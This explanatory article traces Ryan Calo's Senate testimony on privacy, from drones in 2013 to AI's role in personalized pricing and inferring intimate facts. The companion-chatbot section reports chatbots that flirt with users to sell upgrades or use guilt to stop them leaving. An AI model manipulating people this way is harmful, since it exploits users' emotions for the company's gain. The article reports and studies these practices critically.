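# Ryan Calo's 2024 Senate testimony on AI and privacy

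## Calo's robotics scholarship and Senate testimony, 2013 to 2020

Ryan Calo is an American law professor who writes about privacy, robots and artificial intelligence. On July 11, 2024, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that AI makes existing privacy harms worse, and he urged Congress to pass a comprehensive federal privacy law, which would cover personal data across most industries. The United States has no such law. Calo had already given Senate testimony on drones in 2013, augmented reality in 2016 and coronavirus data in 2020, and his view of what Congress should do had changed over that time.

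Calo began as a privacy lawyer, then directed privacy and robotics work at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. He later moved to the University of Washington, where he co-founded the Tech Policy Lab, a research unit of lawyers, computer scientists and information scientists. By 2024 he held a named chair at the university, according to the University of Washington School of Law's *Professor Ryan Calo Speaks Before U.S. Senate* (2024).

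### How American law protects privacy

Congress has mostly legislated on privacy one industry at a time. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals, insurers and certain other "covered entities" to safeguard medical records. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13. These laws leave large gaps. In written answers to senators in *Enlisting Big Data in the Fight Against Coronavirus*, Calo (2020) said it was unclear which activities of technology companies HIPAA covered. Where HIPAA did not apply, he wrote, those companies were "held to the promises they make and not much more."

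The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal enforcer of those promises. Its founding statute forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, so the commission can bring a case against a company that deceives customers by breaking its own privacy policy. Many cases end in a consent decree, an order that binds the company's conduct for years. Calo pointed out in 2020 that Google, Facebook, Twitter and Uber were all under such orders. These orders are evidence that the commission is active, but also that it tends to act after a company has broken its promises.

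States, most prominently California, fill some of the gap with their own privacy laws. Congress can pass a privacy statute that preempts, or overrides, those laws, or it can set a federal floor, a national minimum that states may exceed. An advertising lobby and a civil liberties group can therefore both ask for "a federal privacy law" while wanting nearly opposite laws.

### Robots and the law

Calo's best-known academic work from these years is about robots. "Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw," published in the California Law Review in 2015, starts from the law and scholarship that developed over two decades as lawyers fitted rules to the internet's characteristic features. Calo picked out three features of robots that differ from the internet's, and argued that some of the existing legal answers would therefore not carry over.

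Embodiment means that a robot acts on the physical world, so its software can injure people. Courts have often shielded software makers from liability for lost data, such as a document lost to a bug in a word processor. That position is harder to defend when a similar bug could make a delivery drone fall on someone.

Calo used "emergence," a term he preferred to "autonomy," for useful behavior that nobody programmed or foresaw in detail. For example, a warehouse robot that plans its own routes might find a quick one through a space where people walk. Negligence law depends largely on what a defendant could have foreseen, and it may be hard to find anyone who foresaw that route.

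The third feature, social valence, is the tendency of people to react to robots as if they were people. Owners name their robot vacuum cleaners, for example. This matters for privacy because a machine that feels like a presence in the room can make people feel watched, or lead them to say more than they would type into a form.

The year before, in a paper for the Brookings Institution, Calo had proposed a federal robotics commission. The transport regulator handles driverless cars, the medical regulator handles surgical robots and the aviation regulator handles drones, and each has to learn about robots by itself. Calo wanted a small body of experts to advise all of these agencies, along with legislators and courts, but not to write rules for robots, at least at first. That made the proposal cheaper and less threatening to industry, but it also meant that other agencies could ignore the advice.

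### Drones, 2013

Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2012 to open the national airspace to drones. On March 20, 2013, the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on how drones would affect privacy, especially when police flew them.

Calo (2013), in *The Future of Drones In America*, began with cost, reasoning that cheaper surveillance means more of it. Police helicopters could already look into a backyard, but their expense kept such flights rare. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Future of Drones in America* (2013), a Colorado sheriff's officer put the direct cost of his drones at $25 an hour, compared with $250 to thousands of dollars for a manned aircraft.

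He then went through the Supreme Court's decisions on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and found very little in them to stop a police drone:

- In several cases from the 1980s the Court held that officers who look down from a plane or helicopter are not conducting a search at all.
- *United States v. Jones* (2012) made it a search to attach a GPS tracker to a car, but a drone can follow a car without touching it.
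- *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) restricted police from peering into homes with technology the general public lacks. The public would have drones as soon as the FAA relaxed its ban on commercial use, which Calo expected in 2015.
- A drug dog's sniff is not a search, because courts assume it reveals only contraband. By the same logic a drone could sample the air over a town for drug particles, with no warrant.

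The last of these was his own extrapolation, and he called the application of *Jones* far from certain. He thought private drone users faced even fewer limits, because the Fourth Amendment binds only the government and the main privacy claim against a neighbor, intrusion upon seclusion, generally requires outrageous conduct. He also told Senator Dick Durbin that feeling watched is a harm, whether or not anyone keeps the footage. This is close to the later point about social valence.

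Lowy (2013), in *Drones will require new privacy laws, Senate told*, reported for the Associated Press that Calo and Amie Stepanovich of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, disagreed about whether Congress should set a national standard for drone privacy or leave it to the states. The transcript confirms the disagreement, although it attributes to Senator Richard Blumenthal one remark that Lowy credits to Stepanovich. Stepanovich asked for a nationwide baseline, while Calo leaned weakly towards the states. When Blumenthal suggested that drones were a natural subject for federal law, Calo replied "I just do not know" and spoke of states as laboratories from which everyone might learn. He later told Senator Al Franken he was not convinced that federal legislation was the right move at that time. He was also undecided on whether individuals should have a right to sue.

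His other reason for caution was that the draft bills covered only aircraft, so they would not apply to robots that climb the sides of buildings. That is an argument for a broader federal law. Calo did not want to leave the issue entirely to the states, and he wanted to modernize privacy law as a whole. In the meantime, he backed a federal stop-gap under which the FAA would require applicants for drone licenses to submit a privacy plan and could withdraw the license of anyone who flouted it.

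### Augmented reality, 2016

Augmented reality lays digital information over a person's view of the physical world. The phone game Pokémon GO made it famous in the summer of 2016. That November, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on the technology, which it announced in *Commerce to Convene First Congressional Hearing on Augmented Reality* (2016). The mood was friendly to business. Chairman John Thune warned against heavy-handed regulation, and the four witnesses besides Calo came from companies and a trade association.

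Calo asked whether devices that record constantly would let hackers, companies and governments into the bedroom and the boardroom, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's printed record, *Exploring Augmented Reality* (2017). He also brought a white paper, the Tech Policy Lab's *Augmented Reality Primer*, which divides the legal problems into those of collecting information and those of displaying it.

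On the collection side, American courts hold that people give up much of their expectation of privacy in information they share with a third party, such as a bank. A headset that streams its wearer's whole day to a company's servers would share nearly everything, making it easier for the government to obtain. On the display side, a windshield display might put an advertisement over a stop sign, and smart glasses might show an interviewer an applicant's arrest record even where the law forbids employers to consider it.

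Senator Bill Nelson asked whether a hacker could make a pilot see a flock of birds that was not there. Calo answered with a story about his colleague Tadayoshi Kohno, who was using a running app when a spider appeared on his phone in an exterminator's advertisement. Kohno threw the phone to the ground and broke it. Calo, who teaches tort law, said this looked a lot like assault. He said companies should take particular care "when bones instead of bits are on the line," which applies the idea of embodiment to a setting without a robot.

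Calo's recommendations were mild, and none amounted to a bill. He advised lawmakers not to assume that the technology would keep its present form, and to work out in advance who might attack these systems and how, which computer scientists call threat modeling. He said designers and policymakers should talk to each other and consult people whose experience of the technology would differ from the average buyer's, including children and prisoners. He also wanted everyone to admit the trade-offs, for instance between faster cloud processing and privacy. The white paper's recommendations were explicitly conditional on whatever values a policymaker holds. Calo came closest to requesting legislation in an exchange with Senator Gary Peters. He said that researchers who look for security flaws in products fear lawsuits under anti-hacking and copyright statutes, and that the government should make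 it "absolutely crystal clear" that this research is allowed.

### Coronavirus data, 2020

The Commerce Committee held its hearing of April 9, 2020 entirely in writing. Senators and witnesses submitted statements, and the witnesses answered written questions (Hunton Privacy Blog, *Senate Commerce Committee Holds Hearing on Data and the Coronavirus*, 2020). The hearing examined whether data held by companies could help fight the pandemic, and how much privacy people would lose if it were used.

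Calo broadly favored using data about populations. Google had begun publishing reports that compared each community's travel with its level before the pandemic. These drew on sensitive location records but showed only percentages, so officials learned something useful at little risk to any individual. Calo still urged humility in using such data. Google Flu Trends had predicted flu outbreaks from search terms in 2009 but lost its accuracy within a few years. And if officials sent supplies wherever internet-connected thermometers showed fevers, they would favor communities that could afford thermometers costing $36 to $70.

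He was much more skeptical of contact-tracing apps, which were meant to warn people who had been near someone infected. Many infected people would not install a voluntary app, and up to a quarter of the infected had no symptoms and so would have nothing to report. Where users reported their own status, a political operative could fake a case near a polling place on election day. South Korea and Singapore had backed their tracing with widespread testing and compulsory quarantine, which required far more state power than an app alone. So a voluntary app might expose health and location data for very little benefit, and an effective program would restrict civil liberties. Calo made this forecast while the American apps were still largely proposals, and he called their benefits "unproven" rather than nonexistent.

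Calo's central recommendation was to limit any emergency use of data to the emergency itself. He wanted Congress to prohibit secondary use, meaning use for another purpose, unless the person agreed. For example, an insurer should not later raise someone's premium because of a blood test taken to trace a disease.

Several of his written answers addressed issues well beyond the pandemic. When Thune asked about a national privacy standard, Calo replied that a federal law was "past due," though whether it improved on the states' approach would depend on its strength and on the gains from uniform rules. Blumenthal asked about a plan from a coalition of advertising associations that combined self-regulation with broad preemption of state law. Calo answered that self-regulation had not worked in most areas of consumer privacy, and that an adequate law needed concrete safeguards, enforced by the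 FTC, state attorneys general and ideally individuals in court. Some of the difference from 2013 reflects the narrower scope of the earlier bills, which dealt only with drones, but he had also moved from being undecided about lawsuits by individuals to supporting them.

Another of Calo's written answers is a precursor to his 2024 testimony. He wrote that even perfectly anonymous data can hurt people, because an advertiser who can reach a gambling addict through the addiction does not need the person's name. He had been developing this idea since 2014 under the label "digital market manipulation."

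### Arguments common to the three hearings

Calo complained in all three appearances that law lags behind technology, but he focused on a different problem each time. In 2013 he criticized court doctrine from the era of police helicopters. In 2016 he was more worried about the opposite mistake, writing a law so closely around today's device that the next one makes it obsolete. In 2020 his concern was that health privacy rules might not cover the companies now collecting health data.

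Calo also repeatedly told senators that privacy rules help new technology succeed. He was enthusiastic about drones, which he called flying smartphones, but feared that Americans would reject them if nobody dealt with the privacy problem. He compared them to online shopping, which took off only after security was good enough for people to trust it. In 2016 he wrote that industry and policymakers must address the concerns about augmented reality if people were to adopt it widely, and in 2020 that a ban on secondary use would build trust. The argument appeals to a committee that likes innovation, but it rests on an analogy, and the 2016 hearing included a counterexample. John Hanke, whose company Niantic made Pokémon GO, testified that people had downloaded the game more than 600 million times in a little over four months. They did so without a new privacy law to reassure them. Hanke did say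 that Niantic neither stored camera images nor sold user data. Perhaps that voluntary restraint helped, or perhaps people will accept a good deal of risk for a game they enjoy.

The case for expertise in government has firmer support in the record. Michael Toscano, who led the drone industry's trade association, told the 2013 hearing that the FAA should stick to safety because it knew little about privacy, and Franken added that the agency had said so itself. Calo replied that an agency can learn. The month before, the FAA had written to ask him how it should think about privacy at its drone test sites. By 2020 he wanted the FTC to have a bureau of technologists modeled on its Bureau of Economics. He thought an FTC with that expertise could do a lot under its existing powers, even towards data minimization, a rule that companies may collect and keep only the personal data they need for a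 permitted purpose. He named three routes to such a rule without ranking them: the FTC could treat excessive collection as unfair or deceptive under existing law, Congress could authorize the FTC to write a specific rule, or Congress could put the requirement into a statute.

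## July 2024: three ways AI worsens privacy harms

Senator Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, argued at the July 11, 2024 hearing for a comprehensive privacy bill she had worked on with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a House Republican. Cantwell (2024), in *Opening Statement*, said adding AI to existing surveillance was like putting fuel on a campfire in a windstorm. Calo testified alongside Amba Kak, who co-directed the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the largest technology companies; Udbhav Tiwari, who ran product policy at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser; and Morgan Reed, who led ACT | The App Association, a trade group for small software firms. All four witnesses asked for a federal privacy law, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025).

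Calo (2024) opened his *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record* with three cases. In 2014 the office supplies chain OfficeMax sent a Chicago man a marketing letter addressed to "Mike Seay, Daughter Killed in a Car Crash." Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained personal details of 87 million people through a Facebook app. Only about 270,000 people had installed the app, but Facebook's rules at the time also let it collect their friends' data, so most of those affected had no chance to refuse. General Motors sold data about its customers' driving, which sometimes raised their insurance premiums.

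None of these harms required AI. A mailing list, a permissive app platform and a contract with a data broker were enough. Calo argued that AI turns "a bad situation into a dire one."

Cantwell told the committee about a Seattle man whose premium rose 21 percent after his Chevrolet sent data about his driving to brokers, who passed it to his insurer. In January 2025 the FTC accused General Motors of collecting and selling such data without drivers' informed consent. The FTC finalized a settlement a year later that imposed no fine. It requires General Motors to get consent before collecting the data and bars the company for five years from giving the data to consumer reporting agencies, the kind of firm that supplies insurers. The FTC was able to act under its existing powers, but only after insurers had the data.

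Calo said AI worsens privacy harms in at least three ways. It increases companies' demand for personal data, lets them infer intimate facts from ordinary ones, and widens the gap in information and power between companies and their customers.

### The demand for data

Developers train an AI model by adjusting it to fit a very large number of examples, and more examples usually help. Calo concluded that companies therefore have a reason to scrape the public internet, copying pages that people wrote for other readers. He concluded that they also have a reason to collect as much data as possible from their own customers and keep it indefinitely, because data with no use today might help train a model next year. He had once told a reporter that AI is made out of people, like the food in the 1973 film Soylent Green.

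Kak gave the example of Amazon, which the FTC had penalized for keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely and citing AI as the reason. She also said that Google and Meta had rewritten their terms of service to allow training on user data, and that Meta had notified its European users but not its American ones. Cantwell cited a forecast that developers might run out of new, high-quality public data as early as 2026, and she feared they would then turn to private data.

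Some developers have done so. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, began asking consumer users to let it train on their conversations. For those who agreed, it extended storage from 30 days to five years. This is very close to the incentive Calo described, although users could refuse.

Reed's testimony suggests a limit to the first claim. He said his members mostly used AI on their own business records. A small construction firm could feed its old bids into a model and submit ten new ones in the time it once took to write one. That firm gains nothing from collecting data about strangers. Advertising had also given large companies a reason to collect everything long before they trained language models. The claim therefore applies best to companies that build large models and to those that can sell them data.

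### Knowing the customer and designing the shop

Calo's third claim, that being a "mediated consumer" makes people vulnerable, comes more from consumer law than from computer science. Unlike shoppers at a street market, who all see the same stall, an online shopper sees what the company chooses to show, in the order it chooses, with some boxes already ticked. The company also records how the shopper responds.

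Calo had developed this argument over a decade. In 1999 the law professors Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar coined the term "market manipulation" for the ways companies profit from the limits of human reasoning. A familiar example is a price of $9.99, which feels further from $10 than it is. That crude trick treats every customer alike. In "Digital Market Manipulation" (2014), Calo argued that a company selling through a screen can learn what a particular person's weaknesses are and when they arise, then change what that person sees.

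"The Taking Economy" (2017), which Calo wrote with the researcher Alex Rosenblat, extended the argument from consumers to workers by applying it to Uber. The company watches both riders and drivers and designs the app that each side uses, so it knows far more about any trip than either of them.

Calo's 2024 testimony distinguishes misleading design from knowledge of the individual consumer. The FTC had accused Amazon of using misleading design to enroll people in Prime, a case Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in September 2025. Such design relies on general psychology and requires no knowledge of the individual. Calo was concerned about companies that combine it with such knowledge, and he thought AI would supply far more of that knowledge, in real time.

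### Who gains from individual prices

Calo's main example was pricing. He predicted that AI would let companies charge each person the most they would pay at a given moment, which economists call the buyer's reservation price.

Some invented numbers show what would change. A streaming service rents out a film and pays the studio $1 per rental. A tired parent would pay up to $12 for it, a film fan $8 and a student $3. If the service has to set one price, it does best at $8, where it rents to two people and makes $14. (At $12 it would make $11, and at $3 only $6.)

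| | Most the buyer would pay | One price for everyone | Exact individual prices | Individual prices, each $1 too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | $12 | $8 | $12 | $11 |
| Film fan | $8 | $8 | $8 | $7 |
| Student | $3 | does not rent | $3 | $2 |
| Buyers' combined surplus | – | $4 | $0 | $3 |
| Seller's profit | – | $14 | $20 | $17 |

Surplus here is what people would have paid minus what they did pay. With exact individual prices, the parent loses all $4 of it. The student can now watch the film, but pays everything it is worth to him. The last column is more realistic, because no company knows exactly what each buyer would pay. There the fan and the student each gain $1 and the parent loses $3, so buyers as a group lose $1 even though two of the three gain.

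Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra found roughly this in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), which used a randomized pricing experiment. They estimated that, compared with the best single price, personalized prices would leave more than 60 percent of customers better off but would reduce customers' total surplus. The customers were employers paying to advertise jobs, so the result may not apply to groceries.

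Economists who defend personalized pricing often add that it helps poorer buyers, who tend to have lower reservation prices. The student is a real example of this. But a reservation price also depends on how badly someone needs a thing and what else is available. A person with no car and a dying phone might pay a great deal for a ride home, and might well be poor. Calo's own examples were of this sort. He told Cantwell that when he was trying to make dinner while looking for a film both of his children would accept, Amazon or Apple could charge him more if it could tell he was flustered.

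The *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) reviews the limited economic research and finds mixed results. A monopolist with perfect knowledge could take the whole surplus, but real companies have imperfect knowledge and usually face competitors. Personalized pricing helps some buyers and hurts others, and consumers are less likely to benefit as the methods become more sophisticated. One study it cites found that consumers can do worse when only some companies in a market can personalize prices than when all or none can.

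Whether the result is bad overall depends on what the law is for. In the invented example, exact prices raise the total value of the trade from $18 to $20 because one more person sees the film, so somebody who cares only about efficiency should approve. Calo relied on the legal scholar Robert Lande, who argued from legislative records that Congress wrote the early competition and consumer protection statutes mainly to stop unfair transfers of wealth from consumers to powerful firms. On that view, the parent's $4 loss is the kind of harm the statutes were meant to prevent. Lande was challenging many antitrust scholars who read those statutes as promoting efficiency, so Calo's conclusion depends on a premise that not everyone accepts.

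### Uber, Amazon and Tinder

Calo offered Uber and Amazon as evidence that this kind of pricing had already begun. His sources support less than that.

Calo told Cantwell that Uber "once experimented" with whether people would accept surge pricing, its higher fares at busy times, when their phone batteries were low. The finding became public in 2016, when Keith Chen, then Uber's head of economic research, told National Public Radio that riders with nearly dead phones were more willing to accept a surge fare. Chen also said that Uber did not use battery level to set prices. Calo's written statement more accurately says that Uber "studied" the question. Still, the episode shows that a company can discover a sign of desperation in data it holds for another reason, and that only its own restraint keeps it from using that sign to set prices.

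In the Amazon case, from 2000, customers comparing notes online found that the company was charging them different prices for the same DVDs. One reported that his price dropped after he deleted the cookies that identified him as a returning visitor. Calo said Amazon had charged returning customers more because it knew it had them in its ecosystem. Amazon said it had been testing random prices, and it gave refunds to customers who had paid more. Calo's explanation is possible, but the customers' observations do not prove it.

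Cantwell mentioned Tinder in her written questions after the hearing. Mozilla and Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, had found that American users of the dating app paid between $4.99 and $26.99 for the same service, and that older people tended to pay more. These differences do not by themselves show that Tinder was estimating what each person would pay. The company had earlier charged Americans over 30 a higher rate, a rule that requires a date of birth but no AI. In 2018 a California appeals court held that such pricing, if proved, was unlawful age discrimination. Calo did not discuss Tinder in his reply, but repeated the Amazon and Uber examples and pointed to a new FTC inquiry.

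### Evidence on surveillance pricing since the hearing

The FTC had opened that inquiry 12 days after the hearing. It covered eight companies that sell or advise on technology for "surveillance pricing," the use of data about a person to set that person's price. In January 2025, FTC staff (2025) published early findings from the documents of six of them, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. The six had at least 250 clients in total, including grocery and clothing stores. Their tools could draw on a shopper's location, past purchases and mouse movements. Several companies claimed that their products raised clients' revenue by 2 to 5 percent.

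But the staff's most vivid cases were hypothetical. In one, a store sees that a customer has chosen fast delivery for infant formula and infers that the customer is a rushed parent who will not look closely at prices. In another, a pharmacy withholds a discount from its regulars because they would buy anyway. Some of the companies objected that their tools did not set individual prices, and staff had not yet reached conclusions about the effect on prices. Ferguson (2025) complained in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the outgoing Democratic majority had rushed out hypothetical cases in place of "robust factual findings." He was right about the state of the evidence, though he had voted for the inquiry and supported finishing it.

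In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative tested actual prices by having 437 volunteers look up the same groceries at the same moment on Instacart, a delivery service. About three-quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, with gaps of up to 23 percent. Instacart replied that it had varied prices at random and had not used personal data, and it ended the tests that month. Amazon gave the same defense in 2000, and Instacart's explanation may well be true. But a company would also begin with random prices if it wanted to learn what different people will pay, as Dubé and Misra did to build their personalized prices.

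Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman and continued to scrutinize personalized pricing. In the policy statement it proposed in August 2026, the FTC said it had no power to ban personalized prices outright. But it wants companies to disclose when a price is personalized, on what basis and from what types of data, if shoppers reasonably expect everyone to pay the same. It also conceded that the extent of the practice was "not well understood." On October 28 the FTC (2026) ordered nine large companies to explain how they use personalized pricing. *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) lists them as JetBlue, Delta, United, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target. The orders also cover how companies set the pay of individual gig workers, the side of the market that Calo and Rosenblat wrote about in 2017.

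States and cities have already begun to legislate. Since November 2025, New York has required companies to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. A further bill would make New York the third state to prohibit the practice for certain goods and services, according to Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk*. Seattle's council approved a ban for grocery chains with at least 20 stores, to start in September 2027, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Personalized Pricing Scrutiny Expands as FTC Previews Activity* (2026). The ban, which was awaiting the mayor's signature in early October, would still allow ordinary loyalty programs and discounts open to broad groups. Lawmakers will have to define these exceptions carefully, because a store could still charge individual prices by raising its shelf prices and sending coupons to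 everyone it expects to refuse to pay them.

Calo told Cantwell that being charged exactly what one is willing to pay was the future "and even the present." As a forecast, this remains reasonable. Evidence up to late 2026 shows that companies already have the data, tools and motive to do it, but not how often they use them to raise a particular person's price.

### Companion and therapy chatbots

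Calo thought the next stage would be worse, because AI was getting better at imitating people. He returned to his earlier work on social valence, the human tendency to treat machines as social beings. People were confiding in AI "therapists" and leaving a record of their most intimate thoughts with few privacy safeguards. Replika, a companion app, charged extra for a romantic relationship with its chatbot, and Calo wrote that the chatbot flirted with users to get them to upgrade. In his terms, the chatbot gives the company both knowledge of the person and an interface for acting on it.

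Julian De Freitas and colleagues tested something similar in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They examined 1,200 conversations on six popular companion apps at the point where the user said goodbye. In about four in ten, the chatbot's reply pressured the user to stay, for instance by using guilt or hinting that the user was about to miss something. In experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by as much as 14 times, mostly because people were curious or annoyed rather than enjoying themselves. The experiments didn't measure spending or harm to health, so they support Calo's point about attention more directly than his point about money.

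Companies have also begun using records of AI conversations commercially. In December 2025 Meta began doing this in most countries, using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which ads and posts to show them. It said it would not target ads using conversations about topics such as health, religion or politics. That protects a user who mentions an illness, but perhaps not one whose other questions make the illness easy to guess.

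## Inferring sensitive facts from ordinary data

Calo's second claim was that AI can "derive the intimate from the available." A company can use data that looks harmless to work out a likely answer to a private question about a customer, without asking her or buying the answer from someone who did. Calo's written testimony gave two examples: the retailer Target, which predicted which of its customers were pregnant, and a Microsoft study of new mothers on Twitter. The Target example is mostly supported by its source, but the Twitter example is not.

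### Target's pregnancy score

New parents change their shopping habits more readily than almost anyone else. Birth records are usually public, so a store that waits for the birth competes with every other store. Target's marketers therefore asked Andrew Pole, a company statistician, whether he could identify pregnant customers even if they didn't want Target to know.

Duhigg's (2012) New York Times article, *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*, describes how Pole did it. He started with women on Target's baby-shower registry, who had told the company their due dates, and looked at how their purchases changed. Around the start of the second trimester, they bought more unscented lotion. In the first 20 weeks, they stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc. Many people buy lotion, but by looking at about 25 products together, Pole could give any shopper a pregnancy score and estimate her due date.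 He then scored every woman in the country who shopped regularly at Target and identified tens of thousands who were probably pregnant.

Many commercial inferences start with people whose sensitive trait the company already knows. A model finds what else those people have in common, and the company looks for the same pattern in everyone else. Target learned what pregnant women buy from women who had volunteered their due dates on its baby registry, and a shopper could not prevent that by keeping her own due date private.

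In the article's most famous story, a father complained to a Target near Minneapolis that his daughter, still in high school, was getting coupons for cribs and baby clothes. He later apologized, because she was pregnant. Duhigg heard the story from an unnamed employee, and nothing in the article shows that Pole's model chose the coupons. *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014) reports the doubts of Eric Siegel, who ran a conference where Pole had presented the project in 2010. Siegel thought it very unlikely that the model had identified the girl. One of his reasons was that Target disguised its baby offers by printing them next to unrelated products such as lawn mowers, so the mailer should not have alarmed anyone. That reason is weak because Target began the disguise only after some women had reacted badly to undisguised offers, and the father may have complained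 before then.

Pole had described the scoring system on stage himself, so the evidence for it does not depend on this story. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements were inaccurate, but would not say which. Duhigg does not report how often the score was right. He mentions an 87 percent chance of pregnancy, but for a fictional shopper whom a Target employee invented to explain the system. The statistician Kaiser Fung suggested that Target mixed in other offers because many of the women on its list were not pregnant. Calo's written statement that companies "really can determine who is pregnant" is therefore too strong, though when he spoke, he said more carefully that Target "reportedly" did so. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that Target could list shoppers who were likely to be pregnant, which is enough for marketing.

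### Facts that nobody collected

Target told Duhigg that it obeyed every law on protected health information. That may well have been true, and it illustrates Calo's complaint, because HIPAA does not cover ordinary shopping records. A law requiring consent before a shop collects health data might not have helped either, because Target collected records of lotion and cotton balls and inferred the pregnancy from them.

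Calo took this legal argument from Alicia Solow-Niederman's 2022 law review article, *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*. American privacy law relies on people controlling their own personal information, and she argued that machine learning defeats that control in two ways. People can't tell which data to guard, because they can't foresee which trivial fact will be revealing. And a company can learn a pattern from one group and apply it to people outside that group, as Target did with the registry. The law is poorly suited to what she calls "information that might be about you."

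It is also hard to sue over an inference. *Your Digital Doppelgänger* (2026) points out that a plaintiff has to show a concrete injury, and that an inference can change what happens to someone without a clear moment of injury. People are also unlikely to sue over an inference they never learn about, such as a pregnancy score.

### What the 83 percent measured

Calo also wrote that companies can "diagnose postpartum depression with 83 percent accuracy" from parents' activity on Twitter. His source was *Predicting Postpartum Changes in Emotion and Behavior via Social Media* (2013), by the Microsoft researchers De Choudhury, Counts and Horvitz. They searched Twitter for birth announcements and paid online workers to check that the posters were new mothers, which left 376 women. They gathered about 77,000 posts from the three months before each birth and the three months after, and used them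 to calculate 33 measures, such as how often a woman posted, how negative her words were and which pronouns she used. For each measure, a model predicted whether she would be among the minority, typically about 16 percent, whose behavior changed the most.

The predictions were right 71 percent of the time using posts from before the birth, and between 80 and 83 percent of the time after adding posts from the first two or three weeks afterwards. The most accurate single measure, at 83.4 percent, was the change in a mother's use of third-person pronouns.

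The 83 percent refers to changes in behavior on Twitter. De Choudhury and colleagues hoped their work would lead to early warnings of postpartum depression, but they had no diagnoses to test it against, and they wrote that they did not yet understand how their measures related to the illness. Calo blurred the difference between these changes and the illness, as Scientific American had done earlier in the headline *Your Smartphone Just Diagnosed You with Postpartum Depression*. He left the study out of his spoken statement, but later that month he described it in the same way on a podcast, *Ryan Calo on Protecting Privacy Amid Advances in AI* (Frazier, Calo and Patja, 2024).

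He could have cited a more suitable study, the 2014 follow-up by De Choudhury, Counts and colleagues. It covered 165 mothers who agreed to share their Facebook data, and this time the researchers used self-reports and a standard psychological test to establish who had postpartum depression.

### Why an accurate model can be wrong about most people it flags

Even if a test for postpartum depression really were 83 percent accurate, it would reveal less than that number suggests. Suppose 100 of 800 new mothers (12.5 percent) are depressed, which is close to the 13 percent rate that De Choudhury and colleagues quote from earlier research. If a model flags 83 percent of the depressed mothers and correctly clears 83 percent of the rest, it will flag 83 mothers who are depressed and 119 who are not.

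| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 83 | 119 | 202 |
| Cleared | 17 | 581 | 598 |
| Total | 100 | 700 | 800 |

Of the 202 flagged mothers, 83, or 41 percent, are depressed. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are seven times as many healthy mothers as depressed ones. A model that labeled every mother healthy would be right 87.5 percent of the time but would identify none of the depressed mothers.

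An advertiser might find this list useful, because it raises the chance of reaching a depressed mother from 12.5 to 41 percent, and showing an ad to the wrong woman costs very little. The list is much worse for the 119 women wrongly included, because an insurer or employer that bought it might treat them as ill, and they could hardly correct a record they did not know about.

The low accuracy figures undercut Calo's claim about what companies can know, but inaccurate data can still harm the people it describes. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* describes how abusers use data brokers to find their victims. Even if the address on file is out of date and the phone is disconnected, an abuser who combines enough fragments may still work out where the victim is.

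### Language models

Pole needed data from a registry, and the Microsoft team needed data from 376 mothers. Someone using a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can often skip gathering such data because the model has already learned many associations from its training text. This is the best argument for Calo's view that recent AI worsens the old practice of inferring sensitive facts from ordinary data.

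*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Reddit user who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, inferred that the user lived in Melbourne, where drivers make that unusual turn, though the user had not meant to reveal a location. Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* explains the problem through the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that privacy depends on context. For example, a patient properly tells a doctor things that an employer should not hear. Similarly, a complaint about traffic may be appropriate on a forum for commuters, but its author may not want it in a profile.

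Staab and colleagues tested nine models on 520 real Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. The models had to guess eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5 percent of the time. It did best on sex (98 percent) and worst on income (63 percent). The researchers estimated that it cost a hundredth as much as human labelers and took far less time. Then they ran the comments through a commercial tool that deletes places, names, dates and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86 percent to 55 percent. That is still high for text with every detected place name removed, but local slang and other small clues remained.

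The answers counted as correct were the researchers' own readings of the profiles, which nobody checked with the users. The team chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal attributes and scored only the labels they felt fairly sure of. The 85.5 percent therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader in favorable cases. None of the eight attributes was a health condition, so the study does not test the sort of inference that Calo talked about most.

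Later studies remove some of these doubts. Baiyu Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, used about 435,000 ads that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers. From the ads alone, a language model guessed traits such as education, employment and preferred political party more accurately than guesses based on census statistics. The volunteers had not written the ads, so posting carefully would not have protected them.

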